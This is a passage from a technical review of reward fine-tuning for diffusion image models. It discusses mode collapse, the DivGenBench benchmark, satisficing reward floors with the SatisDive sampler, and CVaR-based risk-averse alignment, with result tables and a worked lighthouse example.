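*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the average-reward term, which KL regularisation only counteracts. Its method divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. For the lighthouses, the shares would be 0%, 17%, 33% and 50%. Adding 1 to every reward would change them to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and preference data do not determine that constant.

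Another remedy is to penalise changes in the output distribution directly. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) adds rewards based on measures such as the Fréchet distance and MMD from the base model's images. It reports up to 29% more diversity than KL-tuned models at the same peak reward.

### Preference Mode Collapse

Tuned generators can also lose variety that the prompt explicitly requests. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures Preference Mode Collapse. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four properties:

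- Faces: the prompts vary age, ethnicity, gender and features, and the score is the average similarity between the faces (lower is better).
- Styles: the prompts name 27 art styles, and the score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the pictures cover.
- Layouts: the prompts ask for two to five objects, and the score measures how much their positions differ between pictures for the same prompt.
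- Tones: the prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation, and the score adds up the spread of all three.

The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev tuned with version 2.1 of HPS as the reward. D²-Align is the method that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Model | HPS | Face similarity | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
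| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO got the highest reward and lost three quarters of the base model's style coverage. Twenty people who compared sets of pictures noticed the loss too. They chose Flow-GRPO for variety of tone 7.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the base model.

Except for layouts, the benchmark tests whether pictures change with the prompt, not how much they vary for one prompt. Even a perfect sampler of p* could therefore fail. If HPS prefers glossy pictures even when the prompt asks for Cubism, a strong tilt will make them glossy. The results support this explanation, since Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone score from 0.168 to 0.316 when CLIP similarity to the prompt was added to the reward.

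D²-Align therefore corrects the reward by learning a shift of the prompt's embedding inside the reward model while the generator stays frozen. It then tunes the generator to match the shifted embedding. The comparison with the two GRPO methods doesn't isolate the effect of this correction, because D²-Align tuned the generator for 20 steps and the GRPO methods tuned it for 300.

### A floor for every picture

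Zhai and colleagues replace the exponential with a threshold. Their target is the distribution of batches of K pictures from the base model, conditioned on every picture having a reward of at least ρ and the batch having a diversity of at least δ. They call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for accepting whatever is good enough. Reward above ρ doesn't make a picture more likely, so without the diversity condition, acceptable pictures keep their base proportions. In the lighthouse example, setting ρ to 2 then gives a target of two thirds watercolours and one third woodcuts.

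No finite tilt can enforce a reward floor if the base model sometimes falls below it, because the factor exp(λr) is always positive and so any picture the base model can make remains possible. At α = 1, 26% of the lighthouse pictures have a reward below 2, and only 30% of batches of four contain none of them. At α = 0.25, only 0.1% of the pictures fall below 2, but 96% are woodcuts, so the practical objection to the tilt is the lack of variety rather than the broken floor. The floor is the zero-temperature limit of a tilt whose reward is 1 for acceptable pictures and 0 for the rest.

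Another theorem is that raising the floor gives the best possible trade-off between guaranteed reward and diversity. The theorem assumes that diversity depends only on which pictures are possible, not on their probabilities, and that ruling out any picture reduces it. By that measure, a generator that makes 96% woodcuts is as diverse as the base model, and every finite tilt has the same guaranteed reward and diversity as the base model. The average DreamSim distance used in the experiments doesn't meet these assumptions. If 90% of the base pictures are near copies with low rewards, a floor that removes them raises the average distance.

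Their sampler, SatisDive, only approximates this target. It uses gradients to raise the reward of low-reward pictures, pushes the good ones apart, and late in denoising replaces the worst with copies of better ones, which then diverge a little. Its cutoff is the best reward in the batch minus a tolerance, not a fixed floor. In the table, the floor is the base model's median reward, and each method makes four pictures per prompt.

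| Generator and reward | Method | Worst reward | DreamSim diversity | Share above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3 | Base | 8.60 | 0.663 | 0.500 |
| | Feynman–Kac steering | 9.54 | 0.306 | 0.570 |
| | DAS | 10.06 | 0.059 | 0.612 |
| | SatisDive | 9.39 | 0.555 | 0.552 |
| SANA-1.6B, ImageReward | Base | 0.41 | 0.706 | 0.500 |
| | Feynman–Kac steering | 1.06 | 0.254 | 0.625 |
| | DAS | 1.10 | 0.016 | 0.599 |
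| | SatisDive | 1.20 | 0.633 | 0.696 |

At equal diversity, SatisDive's worst picture scored up to 0.43 higher than Feynman–Kac steering's on FLUX and up to 0.70 higher on SANA, but 45% of SatisDive's FLUX pictures still fell below the floor. The gain in worst reward on FLUX comes from replacing bad pictures, since removing that step lowered the worst reward to 8.58, no better than the base model's. Removing the diversity penalty lowered DreamSim only from 0.56 to 0.54.

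The comparison is also weak evidence about p* itself, because the steered pictures come from a single run and are partly copies of one another. To help separate the effect of the target from that of the sampler, Zhai and colleagues capped the reward at the floor, so that all acceptable pictures received the same reward. The diversity of DAS on SANA rose only from 0.016 to 0.066. Half of the base model's pictures clear that floor, and under the capped reward they should keep their base proportions, so most of the collapse must come from DAS rather than from its target.

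### Protecting against the worst pictures

Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, offer a compromise between a tilt and a floor. They maximise a weighted average of the mean reward and the mean reward of the worst share s of pictures, minus α times the path KL. The second quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, from finance. If w is its weight, the optimum is again a tilted distribution, with the adjusted reward

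(1 − w) r(x) + w (h − max(0, h − r(x))/s)

The threshold h must also be optimised. With w = 1 and s = 0.2, raising the reward further above h has no effect, and each point below h adds a penalty of five, so h acts as a soft floor. The table compares the targets for the lighthouse prompt.

| Target | Day photo | Night photo | Watercolour | Woodcut | Mean reward | Mean of worst fifth | Effective number of kinds |
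|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, α = 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.57 | 3.5 |
| Tilt, α = 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.964 | 2.96 | 2.81 | 1.2 |
| Floor at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.9 |
| Worst fifth, α = 1 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.662 | 0.331 | 2.32 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| Best image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.0 |

A search for h could stop at the wrong peak. For the lighthouses, the objective reaches 0.80 at h = 2, falls, and rises again to 0.71 at h = 3. Liang and Yu add a quadratic penalty on h to leave a single optimum. Their general proof requires a coefficient above 6.25 when w = 1, s = 0.2 and α = 1, but their experiments with synthetic data use 0.02. They also bound the sampler's distance from its target, assuming bounded rewards. The bound multiplies the error of the value estimates by an exponential factor. For rewards between 0 and 3 at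 α = 1, that factor is e³ ≈ 20 for the ordinary tilt and e¹⁵ ≈ 3 million for the worst-fifth target.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "cat", using SVDD, which draws several candidates at each denoising step and selects among them by estimated value. With a reward for small file size, the mean reward rose from −73.0 under the ordinary objective to −67.1 under the risk-averse one, and the mean of the worst fifth rose from −89.7 to −78.4. With the aesthetic score, the mean of the worst fifth rose only from 5.515 to 5.534. A stronger tilt may explain some of these gains, since the adjusted reward can be up to five times as steep below h at the same α. An ordinary tilt at a lower temperature would be a fairer comparison, but they don't report one for images.
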